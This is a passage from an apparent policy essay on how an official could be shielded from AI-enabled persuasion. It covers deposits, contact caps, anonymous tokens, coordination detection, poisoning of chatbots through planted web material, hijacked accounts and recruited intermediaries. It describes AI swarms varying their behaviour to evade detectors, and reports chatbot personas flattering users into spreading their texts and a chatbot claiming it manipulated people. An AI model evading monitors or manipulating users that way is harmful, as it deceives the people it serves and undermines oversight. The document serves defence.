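Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, replace the fee with a deposit, which they call an attention bond. The recipient sets the amount a first-time sender must deposit, and can keep it if the message was a waste of time. Their earlier paper, *Information Asymmetry and Thwarting Spam* (2004), gives the reasoning. A sender usually knows whether a message is likely to interest the recipient, so a sender who expects to lose the deposit will not write, and the filter does not have to examine the message.

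A deposit deters senders whose messages annoy people. If recipients keep a $2 deposit nine times in ten, each contact costs the sender $1.80 on average. A charming persuader who loses it only one time in ten pays an average of 20 cents. Recipients decide whether to keep the deposit after reading the message, so better writing can lower the sender's cost. A nonrefundable charge avoids this weakness, but welcome strangers have to pay it too. The blog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice* objects that attention bonds would become "a non-stop source of fraud and scams". Anyone who can provoke strangers into writing can collect their deposits.

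### Caps that do not track the sender

Enforcing a cap normally requires somebody to record whom each account writes to. Anonymous tokens avoid this record by using a blind signature, which lets an issuer sign a number without seeing it. Suppose the retired inspector has a personhood credential and his issuer allows 20 new contacts a day.

1. His phone picks a long random serial number x and computes its hash, H(x).
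2. It picks another random number k and sends the issuer H(x) × kᵉ mod n, where e and n are the issuer's public key. The factor kᵉ hides the hash.
3. The issuer confirms that he has had fewer than 20 tokens today. It signs by raising what it received to its secret power d, which gives H(x)ᵈ × k mod n, because the powers e and d cancel.
4. The phone divides out k. It now has H(x)ᵈ, a valid signature on a number that the issuer has never seen.
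5. When he writes to someone new, the phone attaches x and the signature. The ministry's server verifies the signature and checks that nobody has already spent x.

The issuer knows that he collected 20 tokens but not where he spent them, and the ministry can tell that an eligible person spent one without learning who. The phone should collect its tokens in a batch, because if it fetched each one just before use, the issuer and the ministry could identify him by matching the times.

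Tokens can also enforce one cap across several services. Five apps that each allow a sender 20 new contacts a day allow 100 in total. If all five require tokens from the same daily supply of 20 and share a list of spent serial numbers, the total stays at 20.

A token works for whoever holds it, so people can sell the ones they don't need. If they do, the system still limits the total number of contacts, but not how many of them one persuader makes. Tokens that expire after a day are harder to stockpile. Tokens can also make detection harder, because a service that cannot tell which messages came from the same person loses evidence that could show that many senders are working together.

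### How identities, caps and persuasion combine

The expected number of people persuaded per day is

N × r × p,

where N now stands for the number of identities the persuader controls, r is the number of new contacts each may make per day, and p is the persuasion rate. Suppose the persuader has $1,000 to spend on identities. The price of 10 cents is close to the British average for a verified account. The other values in the table are assumptions.

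| Situation | Price per identity | N | r | p | Persuaded per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap accounts | $0.10 | 10,000 | 20 | 1% | 2,000 |
| Personhood credentials | $50 | 20 | 20 | 1% | 4 |
| A better persuader | $50 | 20 | 20 | 10% | 40 |
| A tighter cap | $50 | 20 | 2 | 10% | 4 |
| A perfect persuader, with a very tight cap | $50 | 20 | 0.2 | 100% | 4 |

Making identities cost 500 times as much cuts the number of people a sender can reach by a factor of 500, while leaving the cap loose enough that few honest people notice it. If identities stayed cheap, using the cap alone to hold the sender's accounts to a total of four people a day would require an r of 0.04, or one new contact per account every 25 days.

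A better persuader undoes part of the gain. If p rises tenfold, either r must fall tenfold or identities must cost ten times as much to compensate. The limit in the last row, one stranger every five days for each person, would make ordinary life difficult. But p cannot rise above 100%, so a defender can calculate the worst case, which is 400 people a day with 20 identities and r at 20.

The table covers only one day, but a sender can keep using the identities until the service closes them. If all 20 credentials last a month, the second row yields 120 people for $1,000, or $8.33 each, well below the $48 that Simon cites. If the service finds and closes them after two days, the second row yields eight people at $125 each. How well the cap works therefore depends on how quickly the defender detects false identities.

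The formula also assumes that every contact reaches a different person who pays attention. Real campaigns do worse, so the result is better read as an upper estimate for the given values. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) note that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

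### Five messages to one person

None of these caps constrains a persuader who wants to reach only the transport official. A single account can send her five messages in one morning whether r is 20 or 1, because five messages to the same person count as one new contact. If the persuader wants the messages to appear to come from five unrelated senders, five credentials at $50 each cost $250, which is trivial compared with the value of a signalling contract.

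If each message has an independent 10% chance of changing her mind, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. At 30% per message, it is 83%. The messages are probably not independent, because a good later message builds on her answers to earlier ones, and a bad first message may put her off entirely.

The ministry can also cap the total number of messages she receives from strangers. If only one reaches her before the decision, her risk falls from 41% to 10%, the risk from a single message. The cap also delays messages from honest strangers, and one persistent sender can use up the whole allowance. If an allowance that normally lasts all month runs out in the week before a decision, someone should check who has been writing.

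WhatsApp has a limit of this kind. Meta may restrict how many marketing messages a user receives from businesses, depending partly on how many the user has recently read. This suits advertisers but gives the least protection to people who read everything, so the limit on messages to an official should be a fixed number.

### Finding accounts that act together

A cap per identity protects the public only if the defender knows which identities are acting together. Coordination detection finds these accounts from their timing, links and shared infrastructure, not their arguments. Schroeder and colleagues explain that it generally looks for activity so similar across accounts that the accounts are unlikely to be independent.

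Accounts may act at similar times, as when forty of them repeatedly write within the same minute and stop at the same time. They may link to the same obscure web pages or approach the same people in the same order. They may also share a device, network address or payment card, or use domains that one buyer registered on the same day. A platform can see most of this, while the ministry sees only what reaches its own servers. Even so, three letters from domains registered within an hour of each other would be worth investigating.

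Suppose each account on a platform shares 20 links a week, chosen at random from 10,000. Two unrelated accounts will have an average of 20 × 20 / 10,000, or 0.04, links in common. The chance that they have exactly five in common is only about one in 3.5 billion, but 100,000 accounts form about 5 billion pairs, so one or two pairs are likely to match this closely even if no accounts are coordinating. Real people's choices also overlap more than random ones would, since thousands may share the day's main news story. A detector should therefore give more weight to rare links and look for groups that match repeatedly and in more than one way.

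Once the defender has linked the accounts, the cap can apply to the group. If detection sorts 10,000 cheap accounts into 50 groups and each group shares one allowance of 20 contacts a day, the number of people persuaded per day falls from 2,000 to 10. A shared allowance also does less harm than a ban when the detector is wrong. It may wrongly link colleagues who use the same network address, or members of a residents' association who were asked to write on the same day.

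### Agents that vary their behaviour

Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to make this much harder. They worry about malicious swarms, which are groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content, and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. Older bots posted the same text on the same schedule, and older detectors look for that synchrony. Agents that write in different styles and post at irregular times don't show it.

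How well a cap works depends on how many of the cheap accounts a detector finds and closes. If it closes 95% of them, the remaining 500 persuade 100 people a day. If the accounts vary their behaviour and the detector closes only 50%, the remaining 5,000 persuade 1,000 people a day, ten times as many, even though the persuasion rate is the same.

A defender can still detect a swarm that varies its behavior by testing a suspected group as a whole, although this takes more data and some earlier reason to suspect that group. In the example of shared links, suppose each pair of accounts in a swarm has 0.2 links in common on average, rather than the 0.04 expected by chance. No single pair would stand out, but 1,000 accounts form about 500,000 pairs, which would have about 100,000 matches instead of 20,000. The agents also still need accounts, phone numbers and money, which are harder to vary than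 prose.

Another possible sign of automation is that AI personas are too consistent. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had four small models play eight political personas in reply to 180 Reddit discussions, and used one of the four to score how well each reply fitted its persona. The personas stayed so stable that Olejnik suggests treating excessive consistency as a warning sign. All the models could run on ordinary hardware, so no AI company could notice a campaign that used them, and he concludes that defenders should concentrate on campaigns and the infrastructure that coordinates them. However, the consistency test depends on the content of messages, as does a proposal by Schroeder and colleagues to watch for accounts whose narratives gradually converge, so a persuader can revise text until it passes.

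Most of their proposals do rely only on behaviour. They want platforms to scan live traffic continuously for improbable coordination, with public audits, and to test the detectors against simulated swarms. They argue for judging whether speakers are authentic and independent rather than whether their claims are true, because then no central body has to decide what counts as misinformation. They add that checking claims is not hopeless, since professional fact-checkers have proved accurate and consistent. Judging behaviour has another advantage against a persuasive AI, which they don't mention. A swarm can persuade people using only true statements, which a fact-checker would have no reason to stop.

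Judging behaviour can be unfair to genuine protest movements, which also act in sudden bursts. A swarm may learn to imitate them, and a detector strict enough to catch the imitation will sometimes flag a real protest. A government could also use such a detector to flag protests deliberately. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want companies to tell account holders promptly when a detector flags them, so that they can contest the result. They also doubt that platforms will act voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

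Platforms remove such accounts, but the effect is hard to judge. In July 2026, X announced that it had removed about 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply to people automatically. Straight Arrow's *Bots took over the internet* reports that it was unclear how X had identified them. Filippo Menczer, who studies bots at Indiana University and co-wrote the swarm paper, called the number "a tiny drop in the ocean", since Twitter used to suspend more accounts than that in an average week. Within days, X's head of product said several spam operations were already changing their methods.

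Schroeder and colleagues accept that detection will never be foolproof and aim to make campaigns more expensive and discovery more likely. Zafar and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think defenders cannot win a contest to tell synthetic behaviour from real, and would rather judge the requested action, whoever sent the message. On that view, the ministry should require a second signature on the signalling contract even if every letter about it came from an honest engineer.

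## Influence through channels that pass the checks

Persuasion can reach the transport official without a letter from a stranger. She may give an AI assistant both bids for the signalling contract and ask which is better. The ministry's filter screens incoming messages, so it does not check a conversation that she starts. Messages in other channels do go through a filter, either the ministry's or a platform's, but pass because they look like messages from any welcome sender.

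| Channel | Sender | Origin | Personhood | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | Genuine service | Declared as AI | Makes no claim to be a person | The user starts each conversation |
| Hijacked account | Passes as its owner | The owner's usual files and tools | Passes if the owner proved it earlier | Few or no new contacts |
| Invented news outlet | Passes for its own domain | Usually no record, like most genuine news | Nobody checks websites for it | Readers come to the site |
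| Paid advertising | A customer of the platform | Marked as an advertisement | A person or company may have shown identity papers | The platform sells it |
| Material planted for AI systems | The assistant passes, and the planter never appears | Declared as AI | As for the assistant | The planter contacts no reader |
| Sender the recipient has approved | Overridden | Overridden | Overridden | Overridden |

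### AI assistants

Assistants are the most common of these channels. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter did so every day. Their report, *Americans and AI 2026*, puts use for news at 13% and emotional support at 10%. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries above search results, which means many people get AI answers without opening an assistant.

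News is still a minor use of AI chatbots. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide in a year, but only 1% of people call AI their main news source. Weekly use for news did not rise in the UK and the US, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*.

Political use is smaller still. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) found that 8% of US adults were asking chatbots for election information a few weeks before the midterms. Of those, 40% wanted suggestions on how to vote (about 3% of all adults), and 71% used chatbots to check things they had read or heard elsewhere. A biased assistant could therefore also affect how people judge messages from other sources.

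NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginian who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. ChatGPT offered to compare candidates by his criteria and declined to tell him how to vote. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, worries that an assistant may select facts that reinforce a user's existing leanings, so that the user "leave[s] more confident" without having learned much.

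Much less is known about how months of such use affect people's opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of one conversation, and most of it had faded five to ten months later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a more durable effect, but also from short exchanges. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a longer experiment in 2025, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who chose to use it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, though heavy use may have been a symptom rather than the cause. The experiment measured wellbeing, not changes in political views. A daily user's assistant may also remember past conversations, which a stranger writing a letter could not draw on.

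The main constraint is the company behind the assistant. It operates under its own name, regulators can question it, and customers can leave. These pressures work only if somebody can detect a bias, and a single user usually can't. Suppose an assistant should favour each of two equally good bids half the time, but favours one 55% of the time. An auditor who asks the question about 800 times, in fresh conversations, has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level. If the bias appears only for certain users, the auditor has to test with profiles like theirs.

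Simpler outside audits already exist. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports an audit for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good that put voters' questions to seven AI products. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers and a tenth of ChatGPT's were wrong or outdated. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been off. The researchers replied that they had compared that interface with the public website and found similar results. The errors were not attempts to persuade, but repeating the same questions across products would also help expose a deliberate bias.

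The ministry can do a small version itself by asking the assistant to compare the bids, asking again with the bidders' names swapped, and keeping both answers with the contract file.

An organization can also warn its staff. In the label experiments, telling readers that a text came from AI did little to make it less persuasive, but telling them about the AI's motives may do more. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants saw a general warning before they talked to a model that tried to change their views, and in one study a further group also learned what the model was trying to achieve. The paper reports that the intervention gave some protection. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) similarly reports that models are less persuasive when people see them as politically biased. However,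 someone has to know a specific motive to warn about it, and sender authentication doesn't reveal motives.

### Hijacked accounts

On 9 January 2024, the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) falsely announced that the agency had approved a new kind of bitcoin fund. The SEC later explained that an intruder had moved the account's phone number to another SIM card and reset the password. The account had no second login step because staff had asked X to switch it off six months earlier. The announcement was believable, and the SEC did approve such funds the next day.

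Checking the sender would not have exposed the intruder who used the SEC's account, because the account was real. A personhood check made when an account is created doesn't expose a later intruder either. Asking for fresh proof of personhood may, if the intruder has the password but not the owner's device.

A hijacked account also lets the intruder write to people who already correspond with its owner. Suppose there are 400 of them, the intruder tries to message them all, and the owner notices after two hours. A cap on new contacts would not block any of these messages, because none goes to a stranger. A cap of 30 outgoing messages an hour, including those to existing contacts, would limit the intruder to 60 in that time. However, one message may be enough if it goes to the transport official from a colleague's account in an existing discussion about the contract.

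The intruder has little time before being discovered, because the owner can look at the sent messages and recipients may ask about them. In the SEC's case, the agency's chair used his own account to deny the announcement about 15 minutes after it appeared. In May 2024 the Polish Press Agency's wire twice carried a false report of a military mobilisation, which the agency withdrew within minutes. A private message to one person takes longer to detect because nobody else sees it.

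A login from an unfamiliar device, or a new rule that forwards or hides mail, can reveal a hijacked account without anyone reading the messages. If a request could affect the contract, the official should confirm it by calling her colleague on a known number or asking in person.

### Cloned and invented news outlets

In September 2022 EU DisinfoLab, a research group in Brussels, exposed a Russian operation that had copied the websites of at least 17 news organisations, including *Bild* and *The Guardian*. Researchers named it Doppelganger. Two years later the US Justice Department seized 32 internet domains that it linked to the operation. Some imitated real newspapers, and others belonged to outlets the operation had made up.

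The two types of site need different checks. A copy of *The Guardian* has to use a lookalike domain, which a reader can expose by searching for the article on the newspaper's real site. An invented outlet imitates nobody, so checking its domain reveals nothing wrong. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of journalists and technologists, warns that AI can now produce a working website, a plausible domain history and false organisational records at very little cost. A reporter who looks up an outlet's background may find only more pages made by whoever created the outlet.

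Readers cannot yet use content credentials to tell real outlets from fake ones. Schellmann and colleagues describe a news organisation, an early adopter of C2PA, that can now keep the credentials intact inside the newsroom. But its publishing software doesn't support them, so photographs lose their credentials before readers see them. A reader who compares the organisation's site with a clone finds no credentials on either.

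A false outlet needs readers, and Doppelganger relied on fake social media accounts and advertisements to get them. Personhood checks and caps apply to those accounts, but not to the website. The seizures took away the operation's domains, but registering a new one costs a few dollars and takes much less time than the court process did.

Shared infrastructure can expose invented outlets as well as coordinated accounts, for example when several "local" newspapers use the same advertising account. The ministry can also ask whether anyone it already trusts has met the editor or can confirm the office address. A new but honest trade newsletter may fail some of these tests, so a poor result is a reason to phone and check before blocking the outlet.

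### Paid advertising

Advertisers can buy the reach that other senders have to build. The platform knows its customer, marks the advertisement as paid, and has a commercial reason to show it to as many people as the budget allows. When Meta exposed the Doppelganger operation's activity on its platforms in 2022, it reported that the operation had spent about $105,000 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements. At an assumed price of $10 per 1,000 views, that would buy 10.5 million views.

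Advertiser verification requires buyers to prove their identity. Meta introduced it for political advertisements after the 2016 US election, when the Internet Research Agency had bought advertisements about American politics and paid for some of them in roubles. A foreign organisation that follows the rules can no longer buy such advertisements openly. But Meta checks political advertisers more strictly than others, and it relies first on advertisers to declare that their advertisements are political.

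Many advertisers do not declare that their advertisements are political. AI Forensics reported in 2024 that Meta caught fewer than 5% of undeclared political advertisements in the European countries it studied. One pro-Russian campaign reached 38 million accounts in France and Germany, though this doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind.

The gap comes from a rule that is only partly content-independent. The identity check ignores what an advertisement argues, but someone has to read the advertisement to decide whether the strict check applies. A platform could avoid that reading by verifying every advertiser to the same standard, but this would mean more paperwork for ordinary businesses such as florists and plumbers. Even then, a front company could pass with genuine documents, because verification identifies the company paying the platform but not whoever funds that company.

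Money and public disclosure still limit influence through advertising. Meta and Google keep public archives of political advertisements, and EU law requires the largest platforms to archive all advertisements. Researchers can search these archives for many newly created pages that each ran one advertisement, or for buyers in one country who target voters in another. Archives help after an advertisement has run, so they protect an election campaign of several months better than a contract decision due next week.

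### Material planted for AI systems

A persuader can also publish material in the hope that an AI assistant will repeat it. The material can reach the assistant when a developer trains its model on web text, or later when the assistant searches the web to answer a question. In both cases the user sees an authentic assistant, and the persuader never contacts the user.

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, and later investigators counted more than 3.6 million articles in that year alone, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, researchers from the American Sunlight Project call the suspected tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM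 stands for large language model). NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found far less in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, four times each from Manchester and Bern, and got 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Links to the network appeared in 34 answers, and only four of those used the links to support the claim. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get around safety filters, and for counting some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

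The researchers attribute the links to a lack of good sources rather than to manipulation. In this situation, which researchers call a data void, the chatbot uses what it finds. Ten of the 13 questions were about narrow claims that reputable media had mostly not covered. All 34 links appeared in the 320 answers to those questions, and none appeared in the 96 answers about widely debunked claims.

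The two explanations are more compatible than the paper's title suggests. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids whether or not it targets chatbots, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that somebody can create a void deliberately. Their test used only English questions on a single day in April 2025, but it does show that the network had little influence on answers to the questions most people ask.

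Later audits broadly agree about the Pravda network but find other Russian sources more often. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) collected 300 answers from four chatbots in five languages. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18% of them, but only two links led to the Pravda network. Such sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view.

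*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports a harsher test by the think tank Demos, which put 50 claims from a fake human rights organisation to five models. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner Group, founded the organisation. The answers rejected or debunked the claim in 52% of cases. In 16.6%, they endorsed it, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% dealt with the topic without telling the user that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI and Mistral objected that Demos had tested a retired model and a raw model, not the products most people use. The 16.6% figure is also a poor guide to ordinary use because every question began from one of the organisation's own claims.

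Influence through training data is harder to see because the answer may cite nothing. The strongest evidence concerns state media written for domestic readers. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies. In a large open training dataset, 1.64% of the Chinese documents matched state-coordinated media, about 41 times the share that matched Chinese Wikipedia. The researchers then trained an open model, Llama-2-13b, on additional state media. With as few as 6,400 added documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

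That experiment shows cause and effect, but only in one older, fairly small model. The evidence for commercial models is indirect. Human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's institutions and leaders than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons, and a similar pattern appeared across 37 countries with different levels of press freedom. Part of this gap could come from censorship removing critical text rather than from state articles. The audits date from 2023 and 2024, but co-author Messing reports that newer models complete distinctive state-media phrases more often than older ones.

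A persuader who plants material can't choose who will see it or when. A search engine or training crawl has to pick up the material, which then has to compete with better sources and get past the model's caution. These obstacles are considerable for a national election, which thousands of journalists cover, but much lower for the official's question. Very few public pages compare two signalling systems, so one false trade journal might supply most of what an assistant finds.

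Developers can check the provenance of a model's sources. TildeOpen's developers left the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions out of their training data. Maristany de las Casas wants chatbot companies to share a list of state-attributed sources and either block or label them. But a list of domains misses copies on other sites. ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani site's repost of one article by the Russian broadcaster RT in answers to Italian, Spanish and German questions.

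The official should check the citations first, opening every source behind a claim that matters to her decision and counting five sites with the same text as one source. Roughly half of people who use chatbots for news, or slightly fewer, regularly click through to the sources, an estimate that comes from dividing the Reuters Institute's figure for clicks by its figure for use. An auditor can also ask the same question with web search on and off, or in two languages, and see whether the answer changes.

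### A recipient who approves the sender

Suppose the filter lets one message from a stranger reach the official. It doesn't try to settle the contract. It offers useful figures and asks whether she would like the rest, and she adds the sender to her approved list. From then on the rule is

D = deliver, if the sender is in A; otherwise D = f(s, o, h, v),

where A is the list of senders she has approved. The message's text, m, still appears nowhere in the rule, but she chose what to put in A after reading it.

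In the earlier cases, the filter's inputs describe another person or service, so the ministry can ask for better evidence about them. Here, the official whom the filter protects has changed its input herself. She had the authority to do so, and often a good reason, since she could hardly do her job if she could never approve a new contact. To close this route completely, the ministry would have to overrule officials whom it employs to exercise judgement.

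Approval is also a smaller request than a change of mind about a contract, so a persuader will probably win it more often. Suppose a first message that argues the case directly has a 10% chance of changing her mind. Suppose one that only asks for approval has a 30% chance of getting it, and that approval lets the persuader send ten more messages, each with an independent 10% chance of changing her mind. The chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 65%, so asking for approval first works in about 20% of cases, twice as often as arguing directly.

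Moving the conversation to another channel has a similar effect. If the official gives the sender her private number, the filter's rule no longer applies to messages sent there. Fraudsters rely on such moves. In August 2025 Meta described a scam centre in Cambodia that first reached people by text message, continued on WhatsApp and then sent them to Telegram. Each company saw only its own part of the exchange, and a person who joins a chat by choice looks like a willing correspondent.

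The persuader still needs the official to approve an exception or move to a private phone, and that step gives the defender the best chance to detect or stop the attempt. An approval leaves a record with a time and a name, so the ministry can look for new approvals in the weeks before a large decision. It can also require a second person to approve each exception. A move to a private phone leaves less evidence. The screened conversation may stop abruptly after an exchange of phone numbers, or the official's notes may contain figures that no document in the contract file explains. If the ministry requires staff to record every contact about an open tender, on any device, the official has a routine reason to mention the stranger to a colleague before she decides.

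## Influence through recruited people

The retired inspector who writes to the transport official may be who he says he is. He worked on railway signals for thirty years, holds one personhood credential, writes from his own address and contacts no other stranger that month. He has also spent six weeks discussing the contract with a chatbot that favours one bidder, and he believes every word of his letter. He is now a recruited intermediary, and the rule D = f(s, o, h, v) returns "deliver" because all its inputs are true. When someone lends a credential to a persuader, a service may notice that the holder and the user are different people, but the inspector is both.

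### Four kinds of recruit

Recruits differ in what they know and why they take part, and therefore in the traces they leave.

| Recruit | What the person knows | Why they take part | What may show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwitting contributor | Thinks the client is genuine | Work and a byline | A client nobody can trace |
| Paid voice | Knows that someone is paying, but perhaps not who | Money | The payments, especially if no ordinary business could earn them back |
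| Sincere convert | Knows that an AI is involved and believes in the cause | Conviction | A quiet account that suddenly posts all day, or the person's own answer when asked |
| Co-writer | Knows that an AI suggested the wording, but regards the opinion as their own | Convenience | Perhaps nothing outside the AI company's records |

One person can fit two rows of the table. A commentator may know about the money but be wrong about its source, and a freelance writer hired by a client with a fake identity may sincerely agree with everything the client wants.

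### Freelance writers at Peace Data

On 1 September 2020, more than twenty journalists learned that they had been working for a Russian influence operation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020). Their client, Peace Data, looked like a small left-wing news site. Facebook linked the site to people associated with the Internet Research Agency, the troll farm behind the Louisiana chemical hoax.

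The site's editors were invented, and *IRA Again* (Nimmo, François and colleagues, 2020) concluded that an image generator had made their profile pictures. Supposed staff members recruited real writers by private message on Twitter or LinkedIn, offered $100 to $250 an article and paid promptly, the writers told Reuters in interviews carried by the Dhaka Tribune (2020). One of them, Laura Walters, received $250 for an article that even mentioned Russia's interference in the 2016 US election. Nimmo and colleagues found no sign that the freelancers were insincere. The people behind the site chose the subjects and decided what to publish, so they did not need to dictate sentences.

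Hiring real authors gave the site fluent English and genuine bylines, but it attracted few readers. By late August, its English Facebook page had 198 likes. The Arabic page had about 14,000, but a single post had received more than 9,600 likes in one day, which looked like false amplification.

A personhood check would have found nothing wrong with the writers, who were real people, but it might have exposed the site if it had covered the editors. Facebook instead began investigating after a tip from the FBI. Nimmo and colleagues point out that real authors become "a pool of witnesses", and Walters spoke to Reuters the day after the announcement, but until then the writers didn't know they had anything to report.

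Graphika's *Step into My Parler* describes a second fake outlet, probably linked to Peace Data, that also tried to hire freelancers.

### Commentators at Tenet Media

A case that US prosecutors made public in September 2024 involved far larger sums. The Justice Department's *Sealed Indictment* (2024) alleges that two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT secretly funded and directed a company in Tennessee. It does not name the company, which CBS News' *U.S. says Russia funded media company that paid right-wing influencers millions* identifies as Tenet Media. According to the indictment, the company received more than $9.7 million through foreign shell companies between October 2023 and August 2024, which made up almost 90% of its bank deposits, and about $8.7 million went to the production companies of three commentators.

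Two of the commentators had 2.4 million and 1.3 million YouTube subscribers. One contract paid $400,000 a month for four videos a week, plus a $100,000 signing bonus, and the other paid $100,000 a video. Prosecutors say the company's two founders helped deceive both men about the source of the money. The founders named a private investor, "Eduard Grigoriann", who did not exist. One commentator repeatedly asked for evidence about him and eventually received a one-page profile that described a career at a multinational bank. The bank's US affiliate has no record of such an employee. The investor's supposed representative also misspelled "Grigoriann" in at least four emails.

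RT's employees seem to have had less control over the commentators than over the company's staff. According to the indictment, the views in the videos were not uniform. But one of the accused, who posed as an outside editor, supplied links to about 841 clips, which the staff routinely posted. When a producer complained that one clip felt like "overt shilling", a founder replied that the other founder wanted it published. The producer, a salaried employee, could have refused but agreed to post it.

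The company published nearly 2,000 videos, which drew more than 16 million views on YouTube. Each view cost about 60 cents, compared with one cent at the advertising price assumed earlier, though this leaves out views on other platforms. One founder warned that the two commentators' fees would be very hard to recover from advertising and sponsors, but the supposed investor's representative went ahead anyway. An investor's willingness to lose millions is a warning sign that a defender can spot without watching the videos.

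The indictment contains allegations and doesn't measure whether the videos changed anyone's mind. The commentators already had audiences and many of their opinions, so the money may have led them to produce more rather than change their views.

### What an AI could do in the same roles

Humans ran both campaigns, but most of the deception was correspondence, which an AI can now handle well. Invented editors discussed articles with freelancers, and an invented investor and his three representatives negotiated contracts by email. Prosecutors say that one person played all four. An AI could keep up thousands of such conversations and would be less likely to make mistakes such as misspelling its supposed employer's name.

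An AI persuader that hires people would still need money and a way to pay them. Banks check who their customers are, and transfers leave records that investigators can follow years later. Unpaid converts leave no payment records, so they may suit an AI persuader better than paid commentators do.

AI agents can already hire people for small jobs. RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents post tasks and people accept them, opened in February 2026 and reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that by July the platform claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups. That number overstates the workforce, since some sign-ups, such as that of JURIST's commentator, were mostly out of curiosity. There were also far fewer jobs than sign-ups. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans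 for manual labor tasks* reported just over 11,000 job advertisements, including one for counting pigeons in Washington.

One journalist's experience suggests that the agents are not yet good recruiters. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes two days that Reece Rogers of *WIRED* spent looking for work on the site. He applied for a gig that paid $10 to listen to a podcast and tweet about it, a small example of a paid voice, but never heard back. When he hesitated over another job, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours. Every task was advertising for AI start-ups, and he earned nothing. JURIST notes that a company or developer is usually behind such an agent, so for now these are campaigns run by people, with the hiring automated.

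### People who publish for a chatbot

The clearest reports of sincere converts come from 2025. Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, published that September, describes her findings from hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts. From about April, ChatGPT users, mostly on GPT-4o, began announcing that a persona had "awakened" in their conversations. They posted its manifestos, set up forums and websites for it, and campaigned for AI rights. Some accounts had long been dormant. In the later stages, the AI wrote almost every comment the person posted. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* says that such personas started a project of this kind in about 30% of cases, and quotes a user who joked that people had become "copy and paste bots".

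Lopez searched for accounts that fit the pattern, so her essay can't show how common it is among ChatGPT users. Public posts also can't show how many people believed the texts and how many enjoyed them as fiction or art. Lopez thinks many of these people acted out of altruism and a sense of their own importance that the AI had encouraged.

The model need not have planned this. If its replies flatter a user who likes mystical talk, and users share the replies that move them most, those replies will spread anyway. Lopez compares the process to biological parasitism, which doesn't require intent. A deliberate persuader could presumably be more effective, but nobody has measured by how much.

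Content-independent checks would have had mixed results here. Identity checks would probably have passed the accounts, since they belonged to real people who chose to post. Volume was a better signal, because the users posted far more often and repeated the same material across many forums. Moderators of ordinary forums quickly removed the material. The users then set up their own forums, where no moderator objected.

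Other users took a chatbot's claims to specific people. Kashmir Hill, a *New York Times* reporter, found that ChatGPT had repeatedly suggested that people caught up in conspiracy theories or distress email her, according to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Tells Users to Alert the Media* describes one case in which the chatbot told a man that it had manipulated him and twelve others, and urged him to expose the scheme. Other journalists and experts received similar messages.

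These emails pose a problem similar to the transport official's. Real people wrote in their own names to a well-chosen recipient, usually once. Hill could see the pattern only because several of them told her where the idea had come from. A single email without that explanation would have looked like any other tip from a reader.

### How much a friend adds

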